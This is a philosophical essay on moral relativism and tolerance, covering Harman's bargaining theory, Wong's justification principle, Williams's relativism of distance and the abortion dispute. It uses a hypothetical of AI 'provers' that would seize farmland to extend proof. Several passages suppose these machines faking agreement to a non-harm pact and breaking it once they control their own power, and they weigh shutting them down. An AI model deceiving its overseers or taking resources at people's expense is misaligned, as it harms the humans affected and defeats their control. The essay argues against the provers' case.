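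### Lomasky's rival explanation

Lomasky uses natural rights of the kind John Locke defended to explain the difference between harming and not helping. Each person has her own life to lead, and harming her interferes with it, as would a strong duty to help others. If a novelist had to help other people whenever this would benefit them slightly more than it would burden her, she would always be on call and could hardly call her plans her own. She can take care not to harm anyone, because there are only so many ways to harm people, but she can't arrange her life so that nobody will ever need her help.

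Lomasky admits he hasn't shown that people have such rights. He claims only that his explanation is at least as good as Harman's, and that the puzzle about harm and aid therefore gives us no particular reason to be relativists. This claim seems right, especially since Harman's bargainers don't clearly produce the morality he wants to explain.

Lomasky also argues that Harman's explanation would undermine the belief it explains. A poor woman who learned that the duty to help is weak only because the rich refused anything stronger might well stop believing that harming is worse than not helping. Harman objects that this assumes relativism is false, because a relativist would not think less of a principle for being a compromise. Lomasky finds this circular, because Harman is using people's intuitions as evidence for relativism and so cannot set aside inconvenient ones by assuming relativism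 is true.

However, the poor woman can complain about the bargain without giving up relativism. As Harman sees it, the principle that forced agreements don't bind is part of our moral agreement. If the rich forced the poor to accept the weak duty, our morality is incoherent, and she can appeal to one part of it to change another.

The theory also makes it hard to see how relativism could be the foundation of natural rights, as Harman claimed it was. Lomasky points out that Harman defined natural rights as "rights people have simply in virtue of being people", but on Harman's theory people have moral rights only because of an agreement. The difference matters most to the weak, who would keep their natural rights even if nobody thought it worthwhile to bargain with them.

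### Tolerance as part of a bargain

Suppose two religious sects share a town. Each thinks the other's worship is wicked and would gladly suppress it, but years of fighting have ruined them both, and they gradually come to leave each other's temples alone. On Harman's theory, once each sect intends to keep to this arrangement as long as the other does, tolerance can become a moral demand on both.

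The sects need not be relativists to reach this agreement. Both may believe that God has revealed the one true morality and still be tired of fighting. If they were relativists and one could crush the other without losing anything, relativism would give the stronger sect no reason to hold back. Each sect is tolerant because it gains from the arrangement. Harman's theory implies that people who have agreed to tolerate each other have a duty to do so, but it doesn't imply that people have made such an agreement.

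His theory also suggests that people may settle moral conflicts more easily by bargaining than by looking for evidence of who is right. In the debate between Harman and Thomson (1996), Harman compares moral disagreements to disagreements about what to pay for a house, which have no correct answer ahead of time, except in relation to some moral framework. Thomson thinks people can find out the answers to some moral questions, and she compares some moral disagreements to one about whether the house has a ghost.

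*What are we arguing about?* (2005), a set of lecture notes on Harman, gives his two replies to the worry that relativists will give up on moral arguments too soon. The first is that endless, inconclusive debate has drawbacks of its own. The second is that when two sides want different outcomes, bargaining is a better way to resolve the conflict. The notes suggest that much moral argument is already disguised bargaining. Campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, could say that the old rules were unfair, but they could also withdraw their consent to those rules and urge others to do the same.

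Evidence is still useful in bargaining, since a house buyer wants to know whether the roof leaks. A more serious problem is that the result of a bargain depends on what each side can do to the other.

### A strong party that nobody can hurt

If the strong party becomes invulnerable, like Harman's Martians, it no longer loses 4 units to raids and guards. It then has 14 units without a pact, while the weak party still has 2. A non-harm pact would still give the strong party 12 and the weak party 6, so the strong party now refuses non-harm as well as aid. Its moral beliefs need not have changed, and its invulnerability does not affect whether relativism is true.

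The weak party might still be able to secure peace by handing over 3 of its 6 units every year in return for non-harm. The strong party would then have 15 units and the weak party 3, so both would do better than with no pact. But this is protection money, and it works only while the weak party has something to offer that the strong party can't get more easily by force.

Harman similarly argues that in a society whose morality permits slavery, the owners may have no sufficient reason to change that morality, even though it is somewhat arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. But slaves can organise and threaten to revolt, and it may then be rational for the owners to accept a broader agreement that includes the slaves.

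### Bargaining with the provers

Harman does not apply this theory to machines, but it seems to imply that humans should bargain with the engineers who would build the provers, before the provers exist. The engineers need money, electricity and legal permission, and the rest of society can withhold all three until the engineers agree to build something else.

While humans control the power grid, the provers are in roughly the position of the original strong party, and they have reason to accept a pact of non-harm. If they had their own power stations, they would be more like the invulnerable party, and they would give up the wheat fields and gain nothing by keeping the pact.

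On Harman's theory, the earlier pact would bind the provers only as long as they had the relevant intentions. Human agreements can survive a change in the balance of power, partly because people tend to keep the intentions they already have. But the provers' code makes no allowance for habit. If they foresee that breaking the pact will one day extend proof further, they cannot sincerely intend to keep it after that day. They could pretend to, and Harman allows that someone who doesn't accept our morality may have no reason to refrain from faking agreement to deceive us.

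Harman's theory also makes it hard to see how humans could have a duty to tolerate the provers to the point of starvation. Following Thomas Hobbes, he argues that people can't normally give up the right to defend themselves. Someone who knows she would try to save her life if anyone threatened it can't now sincerely intend not to. Harman makes an exception for very special circumstances, and perhaps a few people would be willing to starve for mathematics. But most people could not sincerely agree to it, and without such an agreement, Harman's theory provides no basis for the duty.

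### What protects the powerless?

Many people would see this as a reason to reject Harman's theory, because it seems to leave people without bargaining power unprotected. Lomasky wonders why Harman's bargainers would forbid infanticide, since infants are in "a notoriously poor bargaining position".

Harman allows in *Justice and Moral Bargaining* that people may judge another society's institutions by their own principles. So even if the powerless get nothing from the bargain, they can still call the result unjust, although doing so would not get the last humans their wheat fields back.

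Coherence may give the powerless some protection. Harman notes that we have made no agreement with animals, but we object to cruelty to them as well as to people because it would be arbitrary to object only to the latter. He also observes that people once considered infanticide as acceptable as his contemporaries considered abortion, and he thinks a desire for coherent attitudes largely explains the change. But he admits that coherence is not an irresistible force, which he says is why our attitudes to animals are weak and wavering, and why we use animals in ways we would not use people.

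Humans who depended on the provers' sense of coherence would probably be worse off than animals are now. The provers might forbid one another to wreck machines, because every wrecked machine means fewer proofs. But they could let a baker starve without being incoherent, since his death would not reduce the number of proofs.

A more promising reply is that the strong may already care about the weak. Parents, for example, protect their infants, who have nothing to bargain with. Lomasky raised this possibility as a criticism, because the result of the bargain depends on whether the parties are egoists, and Harman's explanation seemed to assume that they are. But Harman's defenders can use it too.

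The invulnerable party would also act differently if it cared about the weak party. Suppose it values each unit the weak party has at three quarters of a unit of its own. Having no pact is then worth 15.5 to it (14 plus three quarters of 2), and non-harm is worth 16.5 (12 plus three quarters of 6), so it accepts non-harm. It would refuse if it valued each of the weak party's units at less than half a unit of its own.

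This reply protects the weak only by relying on something other than their bargaining power. It doesn't help humans against the provers, who don't care about humans. Successors with a wide range of human values might keep a pact of non-harm that they no longer needed, if those values included enough concern for people. But humans would have to insist on that concern while the engineers still need their money and electricity.

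## The abortion dispute and Wong's argument for tolerance

Harman's theory protects the weak only while they have something to offer the strong. David Wong's argument for tolerance doesn't depend on bargaining power. In *Moral Relativity* (1984), he combined relativism with an auxiliary premise, a moral principle needed to derive a conclusion about conduct. According to Ressler, Wong based this principle on Kant's idea of respect for rational autonomy and argued that the tolerance it supports avoids the problems Harrison and Williams had raised.

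Wong doesn't try to derive tolerance from an observer's theory alone. He also relies on an explicit moral premise, which need only belong to the morality of the people he is addressing. He can therefore avoid using "wrong" in the non-relative sense that Williams criticized.

### The justification principle

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.
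2. If relativism is correct, some people could reject our values without making any mistake in logic or about the facts.
3. If our case for interfering with these people depends on those values, they could reject it even if they were rational and well informed.
4. So we cannot justify the interference to them.
5. Therefore, we have a reason not to interfere with them.

Wong called the first premise the justification principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a society that restricts its newspapers for the good of the community. Our society recognises a right to free speech, and we might appeal to this right to justify breaking the other society's censorship. But if relativism is correct, the right may have authority for us but not for the censors. Logic and facts alone would then give them no reason to accept our justification.

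The justification principle favours tolerance to some extent whether or not relativism is true, but it favours tolerance in more cases if relativism is true. Objectivists usually think that any reasonable and well-informed person has access to the evidence for moral truths. An objectivist could therefore tell the censors that they would agree with her if they thought more clearly, and conclude that she had satisfied the principle. A relativist can't always claim that clearer thinking would bring the censors to agree.

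### Ruth and Clare

Ruth thinks that a foetus has the same right to life as a newborn, and wants the law to ban abortion. Clare, who is eight weeks pregnant, wants an abortion and doesn't believe that a foetus has this right at eight weeks. Suppose they agree about all the biological facts, including when a foetus can first feel pain. 鍾 (2021) observes in *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance*, a master's thesis on Wong, that each side in the abortion dispute may go on thinking it is right even if neither has misunderstood or overlooked anything.

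A ban would interfere with Clare, so Ruth has to be able to justify it to her. Ruth would appeal to the foetus's right to life. But if relativism is correct and Clare's standard includes no such right, Clare can reject this justification without making a mistake. Ruth therefore has a reason not to support the ban.

The principle can also protect Ruth. Suppose she is a nurse whose hospital orders her to assist at abortions. The hospital would have to justify the order to her, and an appeal to a woman's right to control her body might fail for the same reason that Ruth's appeal to the right to life failed with Clare.

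Some interference is easy to justify. If Clare wants an abortion only because a scan showed a fatal condition, and a friend discovers that the clinic mixed up two patients' results, the friend may stop Clare's taxi to tell her. Clare would agree to this if she knew what her friend knows.

### How strong is the reason?

The conclusion is that Ruth has a reason not to interfere, but other reasons could outweigh it. 鍾 distinguishes the claim that relativism provides a reason for tolerance from the claim that it makes tolerance the morally right thing to do. Wong's argument, as set out above, supports only the first, weaker claim.

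The justification principle would be very hard to accept if it had no exceptions. In Harman's example, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated is on his way to kill Bernard Ortcutt. He may be perfectly rational and know all the facts, and nothing he cares about gives him a reason to let the police stop him. An exceptionless principle would require the police to let him go ahead. Anyone who keeps the principle must therefore allow other moral considerations, presumably including saving a life, to outweigh it.

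By Ruth's standard, a ban on abortion also saves lives. If she thinks abortion is as bad as killing a newborn, the reason Wong's argument gives her is unlikely to change her mind about the ban. The argument is more likely to be decisive when less is at stake. Alice may well decide not to take away Beth's black pudding because she couldn't justify it to Beth, but most people would leave Beth alone even without the argument.

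### An opponent of abortion who tolerates it

Harman discussed the justification principle in his 1996 debate with Thomson. According to course notes from Pomona College, he described someone who believes that abortion is murder but that people should tolerate it. The teacher who wrote the notes thinks Harman has found a logically coherent way for relativists to talk and think, but doesn't understand the state of mind of the person he described and can't see how anyone could believe that the justification principle outweighs murder.

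Harman's description is consistent, since people can tolerate what they strongly reject. Many real opponents of abortion also oppose a ban. But some of them fear a ban would drive women to dangerous clinics, and others don't think abortion is quite as bad as murder. Neither group shows that the justification principle can lead someone to tolerate what she regards as murder.

Suppose that Ruth means "murder" literally, and learns that a couple are about to kill their five-year-old son. Their moral standard permits this, and they have made no logical or factual mistakes. If the justification principle requires Ruth to tolerate abortion, which she thinks is just as bad, it should also require her to let them kill the boy. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the teacher's doubt seems justified.

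A defender of Harman could reply that relativism changes how Ruth sees Clare. Ruth may now think that Clare is acting conscientiously and isn't like an ordinary murderer, who usually knows that what he is doing is wrong. This is a good reason for Ruth to blame Clare less, and perhaps to oppose sending her to prison. But it doesn't change what Ruth thinks happens to the foetus, which was her reason for wanting to prevent abortions.

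One worry in the same Pomona College notes is that relativism would rule out many of the ways people can respond to practices they reject. Wong's argument counts only against interference, so Ruth can still argue with Clare, refuse to drive her to the clinic, or offer to help look after the baby.

### Who has to accept the justification?

In 1987 the philosopher Philip Devine published "Relativism, Abortion, and Tolerance", a critique of Wong. Abortion creates a difficulty for Wong's argument that the newspaper example doesn't, because the two sides disagree about who is involved.

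Ruth can also use the justification principle. She thinks a foetus is a person, and that Clare is about to interfere with this person in the most drastic way possible. A foetus can't understand a justification, but neither can a newborn, and most people would not conclude that they may do what they like to newborns. Ruth will say that the foetus would not accept being killed if it were rational and well informed. Clare will reply that an eight-week foetus isn't among the people to whom anyone owes a justification.

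So the principle requires Ruth to tolerate abortion only if we have already set aside her view of the foetus, which is the main point in dispute. This doesn't refute the principle, which may work well when everyone agrees about who counts as a person, but it does mean that the principle can't neutrally settle the dispute between Ruth and Clare.

### Kant, and people who don't accept the principle

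Kant rejected relativism, and Gowans asks whether someone who accepts relativism would still have reason to accept a principle that comes from Kant. Wong thought they might, perhaps for reasons that have nothing to do with Kant. This seems possible, since people often keep a principle after giving up the theory that led them to it, as when someone who no longer believes in God still thinks she should love her neighbour.

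But a relativist who keeps the justification principle can't claim that it holds for everyone. Callcut's warriors presumably don't think they owe their neighbours a justification, so Wong's argument gives them no reason to be tolerant. As Gowans says, the argument may explain why some people have had good reason to connect relativism with tolerance, but it doesn't establish a general connection. 鍾 also criticises the justification principle for not being universal.

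Bennigson is a more surprising critic, since he derives tolerance from agent relativism himself. According to Ressler, Bennigson takes Wong's argument to rest on appraiser relativism and thinks Wong's type of relativism provides no particular grounds for tolerance.

He also raised the worry that mere disagreement would support Wong's argument as well as relativism does. Ordinary disagreement isn't quite enough, since an objectivist can say that Clare would change her mind if she reasoned better. But suppose Ruth is an objectivist who thinks that people can recognise certain moral truths only if they had the right upbringing, and that neither logic nor biology can make up for a bad one. She believes that Clare is objectively wrong about abortion, but she must admit that Clare could be rational, know all the non-moral facts, and still reject the ban. If "well informed" means knowing those facts,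 Ruth has the same reason for tolerance that a relativist would have.

The argument therefore depends only on the claim that some moral disagreements would survive perfect reasoning and full knowledge of the facts. An objectivist can accept this without accepting the relativist conclusion people often draw from it.

### Many true moralities, but not any morality

In his later work, Wong relies less on a principle that only some people accept. *Natural Moralities* (Wong 2006) argues that there can be many true moralities across different traditions and cultures, but not that every morality is true. The true ones all address the same human question of how we can all live together.

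A morality is therefore not one of the true ones merely because a society accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several limits that Wong draws from human nature. Most people are somewhat self-interested, and societies need cooperation, so any plausible morality will require people to return good for good in some proportion. A true morality must also help individuals flourish. People need a sense of who they are and the ability to act effectively, and Wong thinks they can develop these only in personal settings such as the family. A morality that required parents to care no more for their own children than for strangers would presumably fail this test.

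Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, describes moralities as products of human culture that meet the need to promote and regulate cooperation between people and the need to give each person's motives some coherence. He concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities that meet these needs.

Wong thinks the limits leave a good deal of room for moralities to differ. He contrasts traditions that put great value on relationships and community with others that emphasise individual autonomy and rights. He recalls that when he was growing up as a Chinese American in the Midwest, family seemed much more important in his home than in the homes of his European American friends. Neither way of life need be a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, true moralities in Wong's sense often share values such as individual rights and social utility, but rank them differently.

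Wong also thinks this explains an experience he calls moral ambivalence. Ruth may be sure that abortion is wrong until she gets to know Clare, who has thought about it carefully and shares many of her values. Ruth still disagrees, but she can see that Clare's view is reasonable, and she becomes less confident that her own is the only correct one.

An objectivist could explain Ruth's experience differently, since people also lose confidence when they meet thoughtful opponents on questions that plainly have one right answer. And even if Wong is right, his limits may not settle Ruth and Clare's dispute over what the law should be. Wong says that a society's culture selects among the moralities that the limits permit, but Ruth and Clare live in the same society. Gowans raises this as a general problem for theories that make morality partly objective and partly relative. Such theories need an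 account of what to do when individuals dissent from their group or belong to several groups with conflicting values.

### Accommodation

Wong's later argument for something like tolerance starts from these limits. It seems to go as follows:

1. Any adequate morality has to promote social cooperation.
2. Some serious moral disagreements are inevitable.
3. People who seriously disagree can go on cooperating only if they are committed to peaceful and non-coercive relations with one another.
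4. Therefore, any adequate morality will include such a commitment.

Wong calls this value accommodation. It requires us to leave other people alone, but also to try to learn from those we disagree with, compromise with them, and preserve our relationships with them. If Ruth did nothing to stop the abortion but never spoke to Clare again, she would be tolerant but not very accommodating.

Wong uses abortion and female genital cutting to explore what his relativism implies for conduct. Ruth and Clare might practise accommodation without either changing her mind about the foetus. Ruth could campaign for better maternity pay, so that fewer women end pregnancies because they can't afford a child. Clare could defend the right of nurses to refuse to take part in abortions. They could also support each other's campaigns. But there would still have to be some law on abortion, and Ruth might think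 that no compromise over its terms was worth the lives that would be lost.

Genital cutting, on which Alice and Beth disagreed, raises a further problem when the person affected is a child. Suppose a girl's parents want to have her cut because they fear she will otherwise have no place in their community, and a nurse thinks this would violate the girl's rights. Accommodation gives the nurse a reason to listen to the parents, and perhaps to look with them for another ceremony that would serve the same purpose. But the girl is also a person, and cutting her against her will is not a peaceful and non-coercive way to treat her. If the parents insist, the nurse can avoid coercing them only by letting them coerce their daughter. The nurse might reasonably call the police, just as a doctor might override parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child.

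Wong thinks that any adequate morality includes accommodation, so his argument, unlike the one from the justification principle, doesn't depend on a value that people could reject. But Gowans points out that this strength comes from the part of Wong's theory that isn't relativist. The argument presupposes the considerations that lead Wong to think there is no single true morality, but it bases accommodation on one of the universal constraints, that any morality has to promote cooperation. Gowans concludes that it isn't, strictly speaking, an argument from relativism to accommodation.

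An objectivist could accept all four steps. She may think there is one true morality and still expect people always to disagree about it, because the questions are hard and everyone is biased.

鍾 suggests that accommodation can still vindicate the popular idea that relativism and tolerance go together, because accommodation is part of Wong's kind of relativism. This is true of Wong's theory as a whole. But someone who kept his claim that there are many true moralities and dropped his claim about cooperation would have no argument left for accommodation.

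The third step is also open to doubt. Callcut's warriors may cooperate well with one another while they plunder everyone else. They are bound to disagree among themselves too, so they have some reason to accommodate one another. It is less clear why a morality that promotes cooperation within a group has to include accommodation towards outsiders whose cooperation the group doesn't need. Wong could answer that moralities respond to the question of how we can *all* live together, but then much depends on who "all" includes.

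### Justifying things to the provers, and to everyone else

Wong's arguments are about disagreements between humans, so applying them to the provers is an inference. Suppose the engineer at the power grid accepts the justification principle and is deciding whether to shut the provers down. They are rational and well informed, and they care only about proof. Telling them that billions of people will starve if she leaves the power on won't justify the shutdown to them. If she owes the provers a justification, Wong's argument gives her a reason to leave the power on.

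This is more than relativism alone could do for the provers. But the principle applies in the other direction too. The provers interfere with a baker when they take the fields that his flour comes from, and they can't justify this to him, because he could understand their theorems fully and still not agree to starve for them. If the principle binds the provers, it forbids them to end humanity unless they can justify this to the humans. They could perhaps justify it to a sect that believes people should make way for better mathematicians, but hardly to anyone else.

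An advocate of the provers might reply that the justification principle binds only humans, because the provers' code doesn't include it. That may be true, but the police can stop Harman's gangster without his agreement, because the reason to respect his ends is much weaker than the reason to save Ortcutt. The same reasoning applies to the engineer, who would be saving everyone.

The engineer's case is easier than the abortion dispute because nobody seriously doubts that people owe bakers a justification, whereas Ruth and Clare disagree about whether people owe one to a foetus. If there is any doubt in the engineer's case, it is about whether people owe a justification to the provers.

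Before the provers exist, a ban on building them interferes only with the would-be builders, so the rest of society owes them a justification. The ban should be easy to justify to most of them, since they and their children would starve along with everyone else. But one builder may understand all this and sincerely think that the theorems are worth it. If relativism is correct, he may be making no mistake, and society then has a reason not to interfere with him. By the same principle, though, he has to justify his project to everyone who would die because of it, and he can't. It would be odd to require a justification for a ban that stops his research but not for research that would kill people who never agreed to it.

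### Is the provers' code one of the true moralities?

So far we have treated the provers' code, for the sake of argument, as equal to any human morality. Wong's later theory gives us reason to question this. On the most straightforward reading, his limits apply to answers to the human question of how we can all live together. "Extend proof as far as possible" does not answer that question, and people who followed it could not all live together for long. On this reading, the code would not be one of Wong's true moralities. The argument that humans have no standing to object would then lose much of its appeal, because it relies on an alien standard that would have no more authority than the warriors' rules or the gangster's loyalty to his employers.

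One might object that this is unfair to the provers, since Wong drew his limits from human nature and they aren't human. We could adapt the limits to them. They have no families and little self-interest, so they may not need rules about reciprocity or personal ties. They do need to coordinate their work, and their moral code may be very good at that. Perhaps it is true for provers in the way that a human morality is true for a human society.

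But this wouldn't give humans a duty to make way for the provers. If the provers' morality only has to promote cooperation among provers, it need not include accommodation towards humans. Humans might still owe the provers some accommodation by human standards. They could offer the provers a desert to cover with machines, and listen to what the provers have to say about mathematics. But accommodation is a commitment to peaceful relations, and humans can't preserve their relationship with the provers by letting the provers starve them.

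A third possibility is to require any true morality to help answer the question of how humans and provers could live together. The provers' code would then fail for the same reason as before, and so would a human code that ignored the interests of machines, if machines have any.

David Copp's theory also combines relativist and objectivist elements, and it supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp thinks a society's moral code is justified only if the society would be rationally required to select it, which depends mainly on needs that all societies have. One of these is to maintain the society's population from one generation to the next. A human society could hardly be required to select a code under which its members should die out for the sake of theorems. The provers might form a society with needs of its own,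 but Copp's theory would then justify their code for them, not for the humans deciding whether to build them.

The case for accommodation is stronger if the successors are the machines that have a wide range of human values, keep their promises and look after one another. Their morality could plausibly fall within Wong's limits, or similar ones. If they disagreed with humans about how much land each side should have, humans would have a reason to negotiate, to consider whether the machines were right, and to accept less than they wanted. The machines would have the same reason to compromise, which would rule out starving humans.

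## Williams's samurai and his benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams attacked vulgar relativism but thought relativists were partly right. In his 1975 paper "The Truth in Relativism" and again in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he defended a limited view that he called the relativism of distance. It concerns outlooks that people know about but could not live by, such as that of a medieval samurai. Perhaps no human could ever live by the provers' code either, so an advocate of the provers might hope that this view supports their case where vulgar relativism could not.

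Williams first asked how people should react when they realise that ethical disagreements have no objective solution. He didn't want them to stop reacting to other societies, but he thought it inadequate to keep saying that they are right and everyone else is wrong. He thought relativists and their opponents both draw a single line between one group and all the others. Relativists think a group's judgments apply only on its own side, while their opponents think they apply on both. Williams suggested that other groups are at varying distances from us, and that some disagreements with them matter more than others.

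### Real and notional confrontations

Suppose a young man grows up in a strict religious community, and his cousins live secular lives a few streets away. He and his cousins could each adopt the other's way of life. Williams calls this a real confrontation, because there are people for whom both outlooks are real options. An outlook is a real option for people if they already hold it, or if they could live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale.

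A confrontation is notional if people know about two outlooks but at least one of them isn't a real option. A man in Osaka today can practise swordsmanship and study old codes of honour, but he can't live as a medieval samurai, because the society in which samurai had a place no longer exists. Williams thought that even a small band of enthusiasts could not reproduce that life, and that trying to re-enact it across a modern industrial society would involve a vast illusion. Sometimes people can move between two outlooks in only one direction. Members of surviving traditional societies can adopt some version of modern technological life, but city dwellers who long for the traditional life can't really go over to it.

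According to the relativism of distance, words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to another outlook only in a real confrontation, and people make no judgment in a notional one. Some kinds of belief can be judged even in a notional confrontation. No chemist today could seriously go back to the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but we can still call it false.

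Williams does not say, as an ordinary relativist would, that the samurai's conduct was right for samurai. In a later paper he explained that ordinary relativism is about which judgments people should make, whereas his own view is about certain judgments they need not make. He granted that a modern person can play "Kant at the court of King Arthur" and condemn the injustices there, but he asked what difference this makes to anyone's ethical thinking.

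The relativism of distance therefore has very little to do with tolerance. People can tolerate only what they could interfere with, and nobody can interfere with a medieval samurai. Living societies can interfere with one another, but Williams thought that all confrontations between cultures in the modern world are real, so his view does not require anyone to stop judging other living societies.

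### Can we call the samurai's society unjust?

In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (2010), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that Williams draws the line in the wrong place and has no good reason to draw it at all.

To live by an outlook in Williams's sense, people must make it their own, day after day. Fricker doubts that a group of Western liberals could do this at home with a Yemeni village's outlook. If she is right, their confrontation with the village would be notional by Williams's test, although he says there are no notional confrontations between living cultures. Williams also wanted us to be able to judge the Victorians, but his test would rule this out if no group today could sincerely deny women the moral status that supports their right to vote, and feel ashamed of showing their ankles.

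More basically, Fricker can't see why the possibility of conversion should matter. A historian has to understand what a killing meant to the people involved, or she will misdescribe it. Once she understands it, she can surely think it cruel, whether or not she could have lived as a samurai. It would be tiresome if she only condemned, like a reader of Aristotle who talks only about his views on women and slaves, but she can avoid this without being a relativist.

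In place of Williams's view, Fricker proposes a relativism of blame. If people were not in a position to see that something was wrong, because hardly anyone in their time or culture thought it was, we should not blame them for doing it. We can still judge that they acted badly, and be disappointed in them. Similarly, on Harman's view, we can fight the Martians without blaming them.

Gray (2024) defends Williams in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, offering a new interpretation of what Williams meant by an "outlook" and arguing that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. Gray takes distance relativism to allow moral assessment of contemporary societies and those of the recent past. Where assessment is out of place, the distance relativist practises quietism, making no moral assessment either way. If this interpretation works, it deals with the cases of the Yemeni villagers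 and the Victorians. But someone who accepts where Williams drew the line may still wonder why we should stop judging when we reach it.

Williams thought justice might be an exception to the relativism of distance, partly because hierarchical societies had their own ideas of justice, from which ours descend. Suppose a medieval peasant believed that God had put his lord above him. Modern people can't accept that belief, and they can ask whether the peasant held it only because the lord had the power to have it taught. If so, the belief does nothing to justify the lord's power. Williams allowed that, because of such questions, the justice of past societies remains an ethical issue. So he and Fricker may not disagree much about injustice.

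### Could humans live by the provers' code?

A single mathematician might give up nearly everything else to extend proof, as the provers' code requires. But a human society could not live by the code for long, since the code would soon require it to hand over its wheat fields. The provers' outlook therefore doesn't seem to be a real option for humans. An advocate of the provers could argue as follows:

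1. Moral appraisal is out of place in a notional confrontation.
2. Humans could never adopt the provers' outlook, so their confrontation with the provers is notional.
3. Therefore, humans cannot appropriately call the provers' outlook bad.
4. Therefore, humans have no moral grounds for resisting the provers.

The last step doesn't follow. If "bad" is out of place, so are "good" and "acceptable", so on this argument humans still have no grounds for making way. The engineer at the power grid still has to decide whether to leave the power on. She can decide by her own outlook, which is a real option for her. She can judge her own act and the starvation of her neighbours without judging the value of a life devoted to proof.

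The second premise is doubtful too. We can't adopt the samurai's outlook, and there is nothing left to decide about them. Humans can't adopt the provers' outlook either, but they have to decide now whether to let anyone build provers, and may later have to decide whether to shut them down.

The need to decide seems to be what should govern this case. Williams says the most important thing is whether a difference between outlooks raises a question about what life one group or the other is going to live. The provers raise that question in an extreme form. Fricker suggests that something like this may explain why he treated all living cultures as open to judgment. They have to deal with one another, and people who deal with one another are already judging to some extent. She adds that this can't rescue his theory as a whole, because nobody deals with dead samurai or dead Victorians. But humans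 would have to deal with the provers, who want the same fields.

Someone might insist that the confrontation is still notional by Williams's definition. In that case, people can die because of a notional confrontation, and it is hard to believe that they should have no moral opinion about it. This would be a good reason to reject the relativism of distance for such cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more radical view, which Carol Rovane defends. She thinks relativism is best understood as the claim that people with different conceptual schemes may live in different moral worlds. Judgments from two such worlds can't strictly contradict each other, yet nobody can embrace both worlds. The provers might live in a moral world of their own, but we would still share the same farmland with them, because the separation is only between judgments.

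The advocate could also propose changing humans until they accept the provers' code. Williams imagines Martians who, unlike Harman's, care a great deal about what humans think. They threaten to destroy the planet unless humans agree on a certain form of ethical life, and within a couple of generations humans might do so. Williams says this would not show that the way of life had an objective basis, because the threat would explain the agreement. To maintain the agreement, the Martians would have to keep people frightened, destroy their ability to reflect, or give them a powerful myth. If people could go on living that way without any of these, the Martians would have given them a satisfactory way of life, but only because people could live in it stably and reflectively. Humans could not live stably by the provers' code, however they came to accept it, because they would run out of food.

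### Responsibility for distant generations

Williams thought there was one case, our relation to people in a future society, in which a confrontation is purely notional but we are still partly responsible for the other outlook. We can't live as they will, but we can try to fix their values in advance, or refuse to try. So even on Williams's view, people can't conclude that an outlook doesn't concern them just because the confrontation is notional.

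This is why he advised leaving distant generations free inquiry instead of fixed values. He thought that people who tried to fix later values would have to believe, mistakenly in his view, that their own were objective. If new developments gave us more influence over later outlooks, he wrote, we would do better not to use it.

Williams's warning against trying to determine future generations' values is hard to apply to AI successors, because he was thinking of people who will be born anyway and can work out their own values if their ancestors leave them alone. Engineers who build successors have to give them some final ends, or at least some way of acquiring them, so they can avoid the kind of influence he warned against only by building no successors. If they do build them, the closest they could come to following his advice would be to build machines that can question what their builders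 gave them. Williams admitted that his advice involves some tension even for humans, because a society that passes on free inquiry favours some forms of life over others.

### Mattering to us

Williams makes his best-known argument about aliens in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), and it is not a form of relativism. He asks whether it is a prejudice to give human beings special consideration because they are human. When firefighters hear that people are in a burning building, they don't need to know anything else about them before going in.

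One might think that this makes sense only if human beings are important to the universe as a whole. Many people used to believe that they were, either as the most perfect creatures or as sinners whose fate especially concerned God. Others have felt that human life is absurd because humans are so small compared with the universe. Williams thought Bertrand Russell sometimes wrote in this spirit, and he recalls that Frank Ramsey was less impressed by the size of the universe than some of his friends were.

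Williams thinks people who feel insignificant in this way are confused. They believe that human activities fail a test of cosmic importance, but there is no such test, because there is no cosmic point of view. Human beings are important from our point of view, and that is enough to explain why the firefighters go into the building, even if they don't believe that human lives have cosmic importance.

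The same reasoning defeats one argument for the provers, that humans should not mind being replaced because theorems are eternal and humans are a brief accident on a small planet. If nothing matters to the universe, theorems don't matter to it either, though they do matter to the provers and to some humans.

The philosopher Peter Singer calls the preference for humans "speciesism". In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he recalls his earlier argument that bias in favour of one's own species is in important respects parallel to the biases behind racism and sexism. Williams thought there was a difference. When racists had to defend themselves, they usually claimed that black people were less intelligent or had weaker characters, and these false claims served to keep an unjust system going. But "She's a human being" seems to be a reason by itself, and people who give it don't normally add claims like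 these to support it. Williams admits that this doesn't prove the preference innocent, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

Singer would look instead at each individual's characteristics, particularly whether it is self-aware and rational. Williams asks why these characteristics should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, we also value human beings. If they count because the world is better for containing them, we are appealing to cosmic importance again. Singer, a utilitarian, answers that what ultimately matters is how well or badly things go for everyone affected. Utilitarians often explain this by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everybody's experiences impartially.

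Williams objects that anyone who really took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reports Singer's answer that he had never counted only suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would think an observer who also took in the pleasures would want this. Grau replies that the pleasures would be little consolation to someone who actually felt all that suffering. That may be true, but a judge can compare two people's injuries fairly without feeling either of them. Williams is more persuasive when he asks why such an observer's verdict should override everything else people care about.

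### The benevolent aliens

No other animal on Earth can argue with us about how we treat it, so Williams imagines intelligent aliens who can. If the aliens have come to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. The case is also easy if they have come to help us in ways we can recognise as help.

In the harder case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence and too much attachment to one's own species make societies unstable. So they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities.

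Williams expects that humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and he compares them to members of a human group, such as the Basques, who resist assimilation by a more powerful one. They would appeal to loyalty to their species, or identity with it. Williams thinks we already have this ethical idea and rely on it whenever we give people special consideration for being human. We don't usually need to state it, because no other creature we know can make a similar appeal to its own species.

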